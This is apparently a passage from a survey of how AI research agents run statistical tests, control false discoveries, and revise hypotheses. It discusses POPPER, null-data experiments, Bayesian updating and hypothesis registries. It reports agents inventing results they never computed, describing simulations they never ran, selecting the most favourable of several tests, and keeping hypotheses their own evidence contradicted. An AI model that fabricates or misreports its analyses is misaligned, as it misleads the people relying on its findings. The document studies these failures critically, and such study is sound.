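Miao and colleagues also examined one attempt at each task by a smaller version of Fisher-R1, and 213 of these attempts failed. It specified the statistical model or study design wrongly in 78 of the failures and mishandled problems in the data in 65. They found no purely numerical errors. This version had difficulty deciding what to compute, but when it used the right sample and specification, it got the right p-value.

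Agents also misread correct output. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, examined 128 failed runs of POPPER, their system for testing hypotheses. The agent misinterpreted a p-value in 36% of the runs but implemented the test incorrectly in only 9%. Those runs used models from 2024, but newer models make similar mistakes. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, found that GPT-5.2-Codex sometimes claimed a strong relationship in data shuffled to remove every relationship. In some of these runs it misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

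### Results that no code produced

An agent can also report a result it never computed. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that some agents wrote confident reports in which all the results were invented. Others recalled published findings instead of analysing the dataset they were given.

For the main study, Bertran and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit each run. It read the whole trace and checked, among other things, whether the reported numbers matched the output of the code. It rejected 34% of the 4,946 runs, and the rejection rate ranged from 18% for runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 48% for runs by Qwen3 Coder 480B.

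Fabrication accounts for only part of that 34%. The auditor also rejected runs that estimated the wrong quantity or gave no measure of uncertainty. Two of the study's five prompts encouraged agents to look for support for the hypothesis. With a neutral prompt, the auditor rejected 5% of the runs by Sonnet 4.5 and 19–29% of those by the other three models, though Sonnet's figure may be too low because Sonnet 4.5 was also the auditor. Huang and colleagues found only one hallucination in 128 failed POPPER runs.

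A simple program could catch the crudest fabrications by checking that every number in a report appears in the output of some tool call, but it couldn't check whether the number answers the question.

### Why more tests give more false findings

Any long search accumulates chance findings, whether or not it favours surprises. Suppose an agent tests 500 hypotheses, the budget that Agarwal and colleagues gave AutoDiscovery, and 50 of them are true. If each test has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, and the significance threshold is 0.05, the agent will make about 40 true discoveries and 22 or 23 false ones (450 × 0.05). More than a third of its discoveries will then be false.

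The problem is worse if the agent reports only the most striking result. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code data on 100 people's behaviour and asked for interesting patterns. Claude Code computed all the pairwise correlations and reported the strongest, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities per month (p = 0.019). Ten variables, for example, would give 45 pairs, and 45 independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low 58% of the time even if none of the variables were related.

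An analyst who knows how many tests were run can correct for them. This is harder in adaptive data analysis, where the analyst looks at each result before choosing the next test. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trial in which a migraine drug has no overall effect, but an analyst splits the patients by age and sex until the drug seems to work in some subgroup. The number of splits tried understates the extent of the search, because the analyst would have tried different splits if the data had been different. Similarly, an agent that plots forty variables and tests the three that look promising has in effect compared all forty.

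Optional stopping also raises the false positive rate. An analyst repeats a test as data arrive and stops once the p-value falls below 0.05. With ten equal batches and no real effect, this produces a false positive about 19% of the time.

### Agents on data with no real effect

Researchers can measure how much agents mislead themselves by giving them data with no effect to find. For example, He and colleagues built experiments from real databases, assigning a "treatment" at random and giving it no effect. The agent could change which background variables it adjusted for, which is a legitimate way to make an estimate more precise. It received the estimated effect after each of ten rounds.

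Across eleven models, the reported 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 11.1% of experiments, when it should have done so in 5%. The rate was 7.5% for the first analysis each model chose, before it had seen any results. So searching through further analyses added about four percentage points, and the rest of the excess had some other cause.

These agents had little freedom because the treatment and outcome were fixed. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents much more freedom, asking them for "one compelling, defensible finding" from simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four was 98%.

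An agent might take such a prompt as an instruction to report something, whatever the evidence. Chang Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, explicitly let agents conclude that there was nothing to find. Each agent got 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight variables that might predict them, and had to decide whether it could build a forecast that would beat the historical average. In 110 samples with no signal, four agents claimed they could in 16–44% of cases, while a conventional regression test, corrected for the number of variables, gave a false positive in 8%.

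The prompt set no threshold for evidence, so the agents weren't breaking a rule. Liu then added a sentence to the prompt telling them to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried.

| Agent | False positives, no rule | False positives, with rule | Weak signal detected, no rule | Weak signal detected, with rule |
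|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The sentence nearly eliminated false positives, but it also made the two OpenAI models, Sol and Terra, miss most real signals. A stricter threshold inevitably reduces power, but a regression test with a 1% false positive rate would still detect about 25% of the signals, so both models were more cautious than they needed to be. Opus did about as well as a regression test with the same false positive rate.

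Anyone with a real dataset can run a similar check by shuffling each column independently, which removes the relationships between columns. Rewolinski and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex analyse 11 datasets, each paired with a yes/no question. They ran it 100 times on each dataset and 100 times on shuffled versions. They also varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the column names. The agent gave each answer as a number from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

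They trusted a "yes" only if the average answer was reliably above 50 and the answers barely overlapped with those for shuffled data. Five of the 11 datasets passed. A dataset on California schools averaged 56, but its overlap was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, above their limit of 0.2. The agent usually leaned towards "no" on the remaining five. Yet every dataset had at least one run that supported "yes", so a user who ran the agent once could have received an unsupported finding.

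Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is doesn't replace this check. A second agent read the code and answers and estimated how often a repeat of the analysis would give a higher score. Its estimates correlated with the true frequencies at only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

### Correction, fresh data and fixed plans

The simplest correction for multiple tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 500 tests, 0.05 becomes 0.0001. This keeps the probability of even one false discovery below 5%, but it misses many real effects.

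The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of discoveries that are false. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 0.05 × *k* / *m*. The hypotheses with the *k* smallest p-values count as discoveries.

Another remedy is to retest every discovery on fresh data, as the clinic agent did with its second table of data. The table in this section shows roughly what each approach would do in the example with 500 hypotheses, if all 50 real effects are the same size.

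| Rule | True discoveries | False discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 40 | 22–23 |
| Bonferroni | 7 | fewer than 0.1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 19 | 1 |
| p below 0.05, then again on equally large new data | 32 | 1 |

New data give the best result here, but they double the amount of data required. If the agent split the original dataset in half instead, each test would have less power, and only about 13 of the 50 true hypotheses would pass both. The held-out half also protects against false discoveries only if the agent doesn't keep reusing it. If the agent revises a failed hypothesis and tests it on the same rows, it has used those rows both to choose the hypothesis and to test it.

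Lock Before Reveal, a method proposed by He and colleagues, uses all the data for both searching and testing. The data arrive in batches, and the program fixes the analysis of each batch before revealing its outcomes. Those outcomes count towards the final estimate, but they can influence only the analysis of later batches. This reduced the false positive rate from 11.1% to 6.8%, about the same as with no search. The confidence intervals were also 17–19% narrower than when the agent searched on three of the ten batches and estimated the effect from the other seven. But the method requires a randomised experiment with known assignment probabilities and a question that stays the same throughout, so it would not cover an agent that explores hospital records in search of a question.

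Corrections for multiple tests have a similar limitation, because they work only if the list of tests is complete. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents often corrected their own p-values, but that this didn't solve the problem because the agents had chosen which analyses to count after looking at the data.

Their alternative takes advantage of the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. After the agent reports an analysis with p-value *u*, a program runs the analysis on many random subsamples of the data. It separates those with a p-value at or below *u* from the rest, and reruns the agent on subsamples of both kinds. If *a*₁ is the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent chooses the same analysis again, and *a*₀ is the share for the others, then:

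corrected p = *u* *a*₁ / (*u* *a*₁ + (1 − *u*) *a*₀)

Suppose the agent reports p = 0.03 and chooses the same analysis on 60% of favourable subsamples and 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, which is no longer significant. If the agent had chosen the analysis equally often on both, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03.

In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate back to nearly 5%. It also revealed selection in an analysis of real data on immigration and support for welfare. GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

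The correction works best when the agent has a fairly specific question. If the prompt is "find me something interesting", the agent may almost never choose the same analysis twice, so estimating *a*₁ and *a*₀ could take very many runs. The correction also assumes that nobody changed the prompt after seeing earlier results.

A researcher can avoid the need for these corrections by preregistering the analysis, which means publishing a full plan before seeing the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration can't protect analyses that depend on a language model. A researcher can reword the prompt, change the output format or adjust the model's randomness, and rerun the analysis until a result becomes significant. Since a run may take only minutes, a researcher could also easily try many versions before registering one.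 The plan therefore has to fix the prompt, model and settings as well as the statistical test, and someone still needs to verify that the data were new.

### How POPPER combines tests

POPPER uses a kind of evidence that remains valid when an agent chooses each test after seeing the results of earlier ones. Its name refers to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can't prove a hypothesis but can try to refute what follows from it. For each hypothesis, POPPER repeats these steps:

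1. A design agent proposes a sub-hypothesis that the data could contradict. It sees the names and descriptions of tables and columns, along with earlier sub-hypotheses and their p-values, but not the data.
2. Another call to the model rates how strongly the main hypothesis bears on this test, and the program discards tests with low ratings.
3. An execution agent writes and runs Python code, and reports a p-value.
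4. The program converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. It stops if the product is large enough or the budget runs out.

An e-value is a non-negative number computed from data. If the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1. It works like the payout of a bet against the null. If the null is true, someone who bets one dollar gets back at most one dollar on average. They can keep betting all their winnings, choosing each bet in light of earlier results, and their expected wealth will still be at most one dollar. The probability that they ever reach 20 dollars is therefore at most 1 in 20. So POPPER can stop testing as soon as the product of its e-values reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false positive rate.

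POPPER converts p-values with this formula, where κ is a constant between 0 and 1:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

With κ = 0.5, this becomes e = 0.5 / √p. If the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5 / √p over that range is 1.

Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06. The corresponding e-values are 5, 2.5 and about 2.0, and their product is about 25.5. This exceeds the threshold of 20 for α = 0.05, although the third test would not have been significant by itself. A failed test counts against the hypothesis, since a p-value of 1 gives an e-value of 0.5 and halves the product. A single test can reach 20 by itself only if its p-value is at most 0.000625.

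In one example, Huang and colleagues test the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The first test, on physical interactions between proteins, gave a p-value of 1.0 and a total of 0.5. The second, on gene activity across tissues, gave a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the total to 2.67. The third has no p-value. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave a p-value of 0.00047 and a total of 30.78. The formula with κ = 0.5 matches these totals if the third test is treated as having a p-value of 1.

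### POPPER's error rates and power

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 86 hypotheses from DiscoveryBench and on two sets of hypotheses, each about which genes regulate an immune protein. They set α to 0.1, so the threshold was 10. To measure false positives, they shuffled the columns of the data. The table gives results for DiscoveryBench and for the interleukin-2 hypotheses.

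| Method | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Plain ReAct agent | 7.8% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 1.0% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |

POPPER's false positive rates were close to or below the 10% target, and it found many more true hypotheses than the plain agent. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, gave far too many false positives here. It assumes that the tests are independent and that nobody used the results to decide when to stop. Allowing POPPER more tests per hypothesis increased its power without a large rise in false positives.

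Nine computational biologists, who all had a doctorate or were working towards one, also tested hypotheses about interleukin-2. POPPER had a similar error rate and power to theirs and took about a tenth of the time. But the study included only nine people, so it could have missed a substantial difference.

The results also depended on the model, even though the statistical procedure was the same. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false positive rate was 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the interleukin-2 hypotheses. With OpenAI's o1, it was below 10% on both.

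### When the guarantee fails

The mathematical guarantee assumes that each test is relevant, meaning that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every sub-test is too. In the clinic, the main null might be that the weekday itself has no effect on attendance. A test of whether patients miss more appointments on Mondays would give a tiny p-value, but only because of the longer waits. The test is therefore not relevant, and multiplying its e-value into the total would support a false hypothesis.

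The relevance check is meant to catch such tests, but it also relies on a language model's judgment. It rated 85% of 90 sampled tests as strongly implied by the main hypothesis, while human raters passed 77%. Of the 128 failed runs, 17% involved a test that didn't follow from the hypothesis. Shuffled data may also understate the problem, because shuffling removes the links in the data, including the one between Mondays and long waits. The false positive rate could be higher on real data, where such links are common.

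Each p-value must also be valid given everything the agent has already learned. Using the wrong statistical test breaks this assumption, as in the tumour example, and so does counting the same evidence twice. If an agent runs two nearly identical tests on the same patients and gets p = 0.01 both times, the product of the e-values is 25, but the second test adds almost no new evidence. POPPER prompts the design agent to avoid redundant tests, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

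The design agent's training must also be independent of the data. This is doubtful for public datasets, since the model may choose tests whose success it memorized during training. The shuffled data can't reveal this problem, because a memorized result no longer holds after shuffling.

Finally, the guarantee applies to one hypothesis at a time. If POPPER tested the 500 hypotheses from the earlier example with α = 0.1 and 60% power, it would confirm about 30 true ones and up to 45 false ones. Huang and colleagues suggested two corrections but did not test them. The Bonferroni correction would raise the e-value required for each hypothesis from 10 to 5,000. The e-BH procedure, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, would accept *k* hypotheses if each had an e-value of at least 500 / (0.1 × *k*). To accept ten, each would need an e-value of at least 500, which three relevant and valid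 tests would produce if each had a p-value just under 0.004.

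## Revising a hypothesis when the evidence disagrees

A sound test helps only if the agent revises its beliefs when the result contradicts them. In round two, the clinic agent dropped its weekday hypothesis after the Monday gap disappeared among appointments with similar waits. It could have produced the same table and kept the hypothesis anyway. An agent can also abandon a conclusion too readily, when the rest of its evidence still supports it.

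### How far a result should move a belief

For a hypothesis H and a result E, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 0.7. It runs a test with 80% power and a 10% false positive rate, and finds no effect. This null result has a probability of 0.2 if the hypothesis is true and 0.9 if it is false. The posterior is (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.34. The hypothesis is now more likely false than true, but the agent has no reason to discard it yet.

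Repeated updates are easier to follow as odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H). The null result multiplies the prior odds of 2.33 by 0.22, which gives 0.52. A second null result from an independent test of the same quality would lower the odds to 0.12, or a probability of about 0.10. If the second result were positive, it would multiply the odds by 8 and raise the probability to about 0.81. The order of the results does not affect the final odds, and a result that is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false should leave the odds unchanged.

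The rule also limits how often tests can boost an agent's confidence. In the first test, a positive result would have raised the probability to 0.95. The agent had a 59% chance of a positive result and a 41% chance of a null one. Weighted by those chances, the two posteriors average 0.7, the probability the agent started with. An agent whose confidence rises whatever it finds is therefore not following the rule.

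Bayes' rule takes as given the probabilities of the result if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, so the agent has to judge whether the test was sound. If a coding error would have produced a null result either way, both probabilities are close to 1 and the agent's belief should barely change. The rule also can't supply a replacement for a failed hypothesis, so the clinic agent had to think of long waits itself.

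### Evidence that agents gathered but did not use

The most detailed evidence on whether agents revise their hypotheses comes from Ríos-García and colleagues, who ran agents more than 25,000 times for a study released in April 2026. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They ran each model in two simple scaffolds, ReAct and one in which the model returns its tool calls in a fixed format.

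Four of the eight domains mainly require following a procedure: simulating molecules, building models of surfaces, training a program to predict the properties of materials, and operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, requires searching through many possible routes. In the other three, the agent has to identify something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution, or the layout of a network of resistors.

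Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in 626 of the ReAct traces and added links between them, for example from a result to a hypothesis it contradicts. A result counts as unused evidence if it has no link to any later step, and a trace counts as having no belief updates if no hypothesis in it leads to a revised version.

By these definitions, the agent left evidence unused in 68% of the traces. In 71%, it never revised a hypothesis, and it revised one because of contrary evidence in only 26%. It stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it in 53%, and it used several independent tests on the same hypothesis in only 7%.

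In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tries to identify a molecule from a spectrum that shows how many hydrogen atoms occupy each kind of position. It proposes an isopropyl ester and simulates that molecule's spectrum. The simulation has a signal for six hydrogens where the real spectrum has a signal for three. Claude writes, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but soon afterwards submits the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can contain errors. In another trace, a tool returns 20 candidate molecules, including the right one, but Claude never goes back to the list and instead guesses structures one at a time.

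The rate of unused evidence was 82% in the procedural domains, 66% in synthesis planning and 60% in the domains with something hidden to identify. Untested claims were more common in that last group, at 63%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason in much the same way whatever the task requires. The models differed more:

| Share of traces with the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
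|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence left unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No hypothesis revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision because of contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Claude performed best overall but left evidence unused in the largest share of traces. A trace seems to count if it contains even one unused result, and Claude made more tool calls than the other models, so it had more chances to leave one. Some results, such as a routine list of files, need no follow-up. The 71% of traces without a revision also include any in which the first hypothesis was right. The figures therefore don't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence, or that they should have revised their hypotheses in 71% of runs.

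The last row of the table is closer to a count of real failures. In nearly a quarter of Claude's traces, evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither revised it nor proposed an alternative. Claude revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in a larger share of traces, though a single trace can include both.

### How far to trust the labels

Three experts checked Claude's labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But they appear to have judged the labels Claude had applied, which would reveal a wrong link more readily than a missing one, and evidence counts as unused when it has no link. Claude also read each trace in short, overlapping windows and was told to omit a link when in doubt. If an agent used a result many steps later, or without mentioning it, Claude could have recorded that result as unused.

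A model can also use a result without mentioning it, or write that it has changed its mind and then act as before, as in the isopropyl case. The traces are better evidence of what an auditor could verify than of everything the model computed.

The models' age also limits the findings. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Claude revised after contrary evidence about twice as often as GPT-4o, so current models may do better still. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a similar trend among models without agent training, with larger and more capable ones updating more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

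### Better scaffolds, better examples and repeated runs

Ríos-García and colleagues also analysed what predicts success on the tasks. They measured each language model's knowledge and reasoning with separate questions for each domain, then fitted a statistical model to the results of the runs. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation explained by the statistical model, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the choice of scaffold for only 1.5%.

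They argue from this that better scaffolds alone can't repair the agents' reasoning. The comparison is too narrow to support such a general claim. Both scaffolds add each result to the history, but neither keeps a list of hypotheses or prompts the agent to reconsider them. The 1.5% also describes differences in success and doesn't directly measure how often agents revised their beliefs.

The researchers also tested whether a good start helps by replaying part of an earlier run, including its reasoning, tool calls and results, and letting the agent continue. One or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate for predicting the properties of materials. For spectra, ions and synthesis planning, success improved only when the replay included all but the last one or two steps, when most of the work was already done. A short example of good investigation did not get the agents to continue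 in the same way.

Success was also hard to repeat, so one correct answer gave little assurance of another. For spectra and ions, Pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, fell below 5% by four to six attempts. If every task were equally hard, an agent with a 47% success rate would have a Pass^k of about 5% at four attempts. Pass^k can't fall below the share of tasks that an agent always solves, so there were hardly any such tasks in these two domains.

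### Calculating a posterior

In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues tested the narrower skill of working out the right posterior when all the evidence is in one prompt. In their ProteinWorld environment, a model assigns a protein to one of eight classes after a series of six experiments. A program generates the classes, the experiments and the numbers that connect them, so the model can't rely on remembered biology. The prompt gives the prior probability of each class, the probabilities needed to interpret each experiment, and all the results so far.

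The researchers compared each answer with the exact posterior. They also let a perfect Bayesian reasoner choose its own experiments, to see how much the models' errors hurt their performance. A second environment used a game of 20 Questions about animals. There, the researchers computed the correct posterior from the model's own estimates of how likely each animal is to produce each reply, so the test measures whether the model is consistent with itself.

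Five open models were first tested without a reasoning mode, so they stated probabilities immediately. All five departed from Bayes' rule after a few experiments. By the end, in both environments, the probability they gave the true answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than the perfect reasoner's. The newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

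Three of the models could also reason before answering. When they did, their posteriors in the simple version of ProteinWorld were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, matched the perfect reasoner throughout. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes in calculations the models had set up correctly. In 20 Questions, Gemma's beliefs stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

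In the hard version, no formula gives the probability of a result, so a reasoner has to approximate it, for instance by simulating many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported the output of a simulation it had never run. Once it had Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the perfect reasoner.

Consistency depended on whether a model gave related probabilities in the same conversation. Suppose a model gives one team a 0.6 chance of winning a match and its opponent a 0.5 chance, with no draws possible. A bettor could sell the model a ticket on each team that pays $1 if that team wins, collecting $1.10 in total and paying out only $1. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate chats, they could construct guaranteed losses like this in more than half of the scenarios for almost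 every model and type of inconsistency. Within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. AutoDiscovery collects its priors and posteriors in separate calls, so some of the belief shifts it rewards may reflect this kind of inconsistency.

### Correct arithmetic with the wrong probabilities

Applying Bayes' rule exactly gives accurate beliefs only if the probabilities that go into it are accurate. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared models' updated beliefs with what Bayes' rule would give, and called the difference the information processing gap. Some ways of having a model take in evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often led to better performance on the task than the exact calculation.

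Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong. In the example with a prior of 0.7, suppose the dataset is so small that the test would miss a real effect 60% of the time, but the agent assumes 20%. Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.34 with the agent's assumption and 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.27), or about 0.61, with the correct rate. An agent that lowered its belief only to 0.55, without any clear calculation, would break Bayes' rule but end up closer to 0.61 than one that applied the rule with the wrong rate.

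An agent that underreacts to a null result may be making a rough allowance for a weak test rather than simply resisting revision. This is a poor substitute for calculating the test's power, because the same habit would also lead the agent to keep a false hypothesis despite strong evidence against it.

### Why agents that can calculate may still fail to revise

The findings of Filbry and of Ríos-García seem to conflict because they concern different parts of revising a hypothesis. In ProteinWorld, the prompt lists the hypotheses, provides the numbers needed to interpret every result and instructs the model to give a posterior, so the model doesn't have to recognize on its own that a result matters. An agent working with spectra may have formed its hypothesis twenty messages earlier, and no one prompts it to consider what the latest result implies for that hypothesis. It has to relate the two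 while also choosing tools and reading their output.

In the isopropyl trace, Claude noticed the contradiction but had no estimate of how often the simulator would show six hydrogens for a molecule whose real spectrum shows three. If such errors are very rare, the result should have nearly eliminated the hypothesis. Claude set the result aside just because an error was possible. An agent may also avoid contrary evidence by choosing tests that favour its hypothesis, or interpret results to fit a belief that its prompt assigned.

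The two studies have no models in common. Three of the six models that Filbry and colleagues tested came out in 2026, after every model in the other study, so improvements in the models may explain part of the difference. A direct comparison would give the same model the same investigation twice, once as usual and once with a request for updated probabilities after every result. If the model did much better with the requests, its main problem would be noticing when to revise. If it did no better, the problem would more likely be estimating the probabilities.

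### When a supporting result turns out to be wrong

Sometimes an agent loses evidence it already had. It may discover that one of its analyses used the wrong column, or a user may report that part of the data is faulty. The agent should then discard any affected result and judge the hypothesis on the remaining evidence.

Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, and two independent results support it with likelihood ratios of 4 and 3. The odds in its favor are then 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. If the first result turns out to be invalid, the odds fall to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, which still favors the hypothesis.

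*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether ten open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters revise their answers correctly when a statement is withdrawn. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. In one example, B has both priority and the highest score, and the model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score. In other cases another candidate scores higher, so the answer should change.

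Three more tasks apply the same idea to tracking a changing situation (bAbI) and to logical inference (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table shows average accuracy. In the last two columns, the model wrote a brief explanation before its second answer.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
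| Priority | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

On three of the four tasks, the models did worse when the right answer stayed the same than when it changed. They tended to abandon a conclusion when one reason for it was lost. Brief reasoning helped a lot, but a gap remained on those tasks. Some of the written explanations contain the same mistake. For example, after a candidate lost priority, a model might leave it out of the comparison of scores.

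The researchers checked only the answers, so these scores don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a trace. The scores also show that models sometimes change answers they should keep, so failure to revise isn't the only problem. However, withdrawing a fact and repeating the question may suggest that the user wants a different answer. Telling the models to judge independently, without assuming that the answer should change, raised accuracy in the cases where it should stay by only 1.8 percentage points on average. Asking them to consider the remaining evidence raised it by 3.2 points. The models are also small by current standards, and even among them, larger models weren't reliably more accurate. On the priority task, Llama 3.1 8B kept the right answer 91% of the time, while the larger Qwen3-14B kept it only 17% of the time.

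### Keeping a record of hypotheses and beliefs

One remedy is to make the agent record each hypothesis, how likely it thinks the hypothesis is, and which evidence changed that estimate. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces a scaffold for this, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which gives the agent a registry from which nothing can be deleted. The agent enters each hypothesis with a prior and a testable prediction. After a test, it attaches the result, says whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis, and gives a new probability with a reason.

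The registry lets the agent change a hypothesis's probability only if it attaches evidence it has certified as trustworthy. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. In the earlier example, one null result would leave the hypothesis open at 0.34, and a second would lower it to 0.10, where the agent could mark it as refuted. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it has to shelve it and give a reason. The agent can also refine or merge hypotheses, but only after some testing.

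Takahara and Mizoguchi had GPT-5.5 investigate which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favours for different compounds, and why. In one run, the agent proposed that differences in size or bonding could make two metals alternate in a crystal even when their charges were equal. This hypothesis started with a score of 0.45, and two tests raised it to 0.83. A textbook explanation for another pattern started at 0.50 and fell to 0.14. The agent refined that explanation and gave the new version 0.58, but further evidence lowered the score to 0.18. The researchers could use the registry to trace each change to a particular result.

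They also compared three runs that used the protocol with three in which GPT-5.5 wrote plans and revised them as it worked. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief. This difference is partly due to the study's design. Attaching evidence in the registry counts as a belief update whenever the probability changes, but the planning agent had no registry and may have revised its beliefs without stating a probability. The study shows that the protocol produces a clearer record, but not whether it produces better findings, because it doesn't compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions.

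The record depends on the agent's honesty and judgment, since the agent both certifies the evidence and chooses the new probability. It doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule, and it could decline to certify a result that counts against its hypothesis. No hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 ended up below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have given high priors only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested them hard enough.

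Merged hypotheses had an average prior probability of 0.81, compared with 0.35 for entirely new ones. The higher prior could be reasonable if tests had already supported the original hypotheses. But if a merged hypothesis includes every claim from the originals, it can't be more probable than the least probable of them, so merging alone should never raise confidence.

Weaker models made less use of the protocol. GPT-5.4 mini left an average of 36% of its hypotheses unresolved. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results to them. The protocol was meant to prevent this failure to connect evidence with beliefs.

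*EvoBelief* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that work in one environment for a long time. When evidence supports a hypothesis about how the environment works, the agent turns it into a reusable rule. The agent revises, narrows or retires the rule when later evidence contradicts it.

### Hypotheses that a program can run

A sentence can survive a failed prediction because its author can reinterpret it. An equation leaves less room for this. In the system that Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, describe, each hypothesis is a structural causal model, which specifies what affects what and by which equations. The agent normally keeps six competing models and repeats these steps:

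1. It chooses an experiment for which the models make different predictions, and records each prediction before seeing the result.
2. It compares the predictions with the result and describes any pattern in the errors.
3. It revises the models by adding or removing a causal link or hidden factor, replacing an equation, or adjusting a number. It prefers the smallest change that would explain the errors.
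4. It checks each revised model against all the earlier experiments and discards any that now contradict them.

The last step guards against revisions that explain the latest surprising result but no longer fit earlier ones. In one simulated world, two objects interact through a force that weakens with distance. By round 9, the agent had a law in which the force is inversely proportional to distance, but this law predicted too strong a force at intermediate distances. By round 30, the agent had added a factor that makes the force weaken faster. Errors remained at very short distances, and by round 59 another change had corrected them.

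Zhao and colleagues tested agents in 22 such worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. With GPT-5.5, EvoSCM succeeded on a single attempt 56% of the time, compared with 7% for the basic agent. With GPT-5.4, the rates were 38% and 2%. On a separate set of 45 simulated gene networks, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the exact network in 77% of runs, up from 19%.

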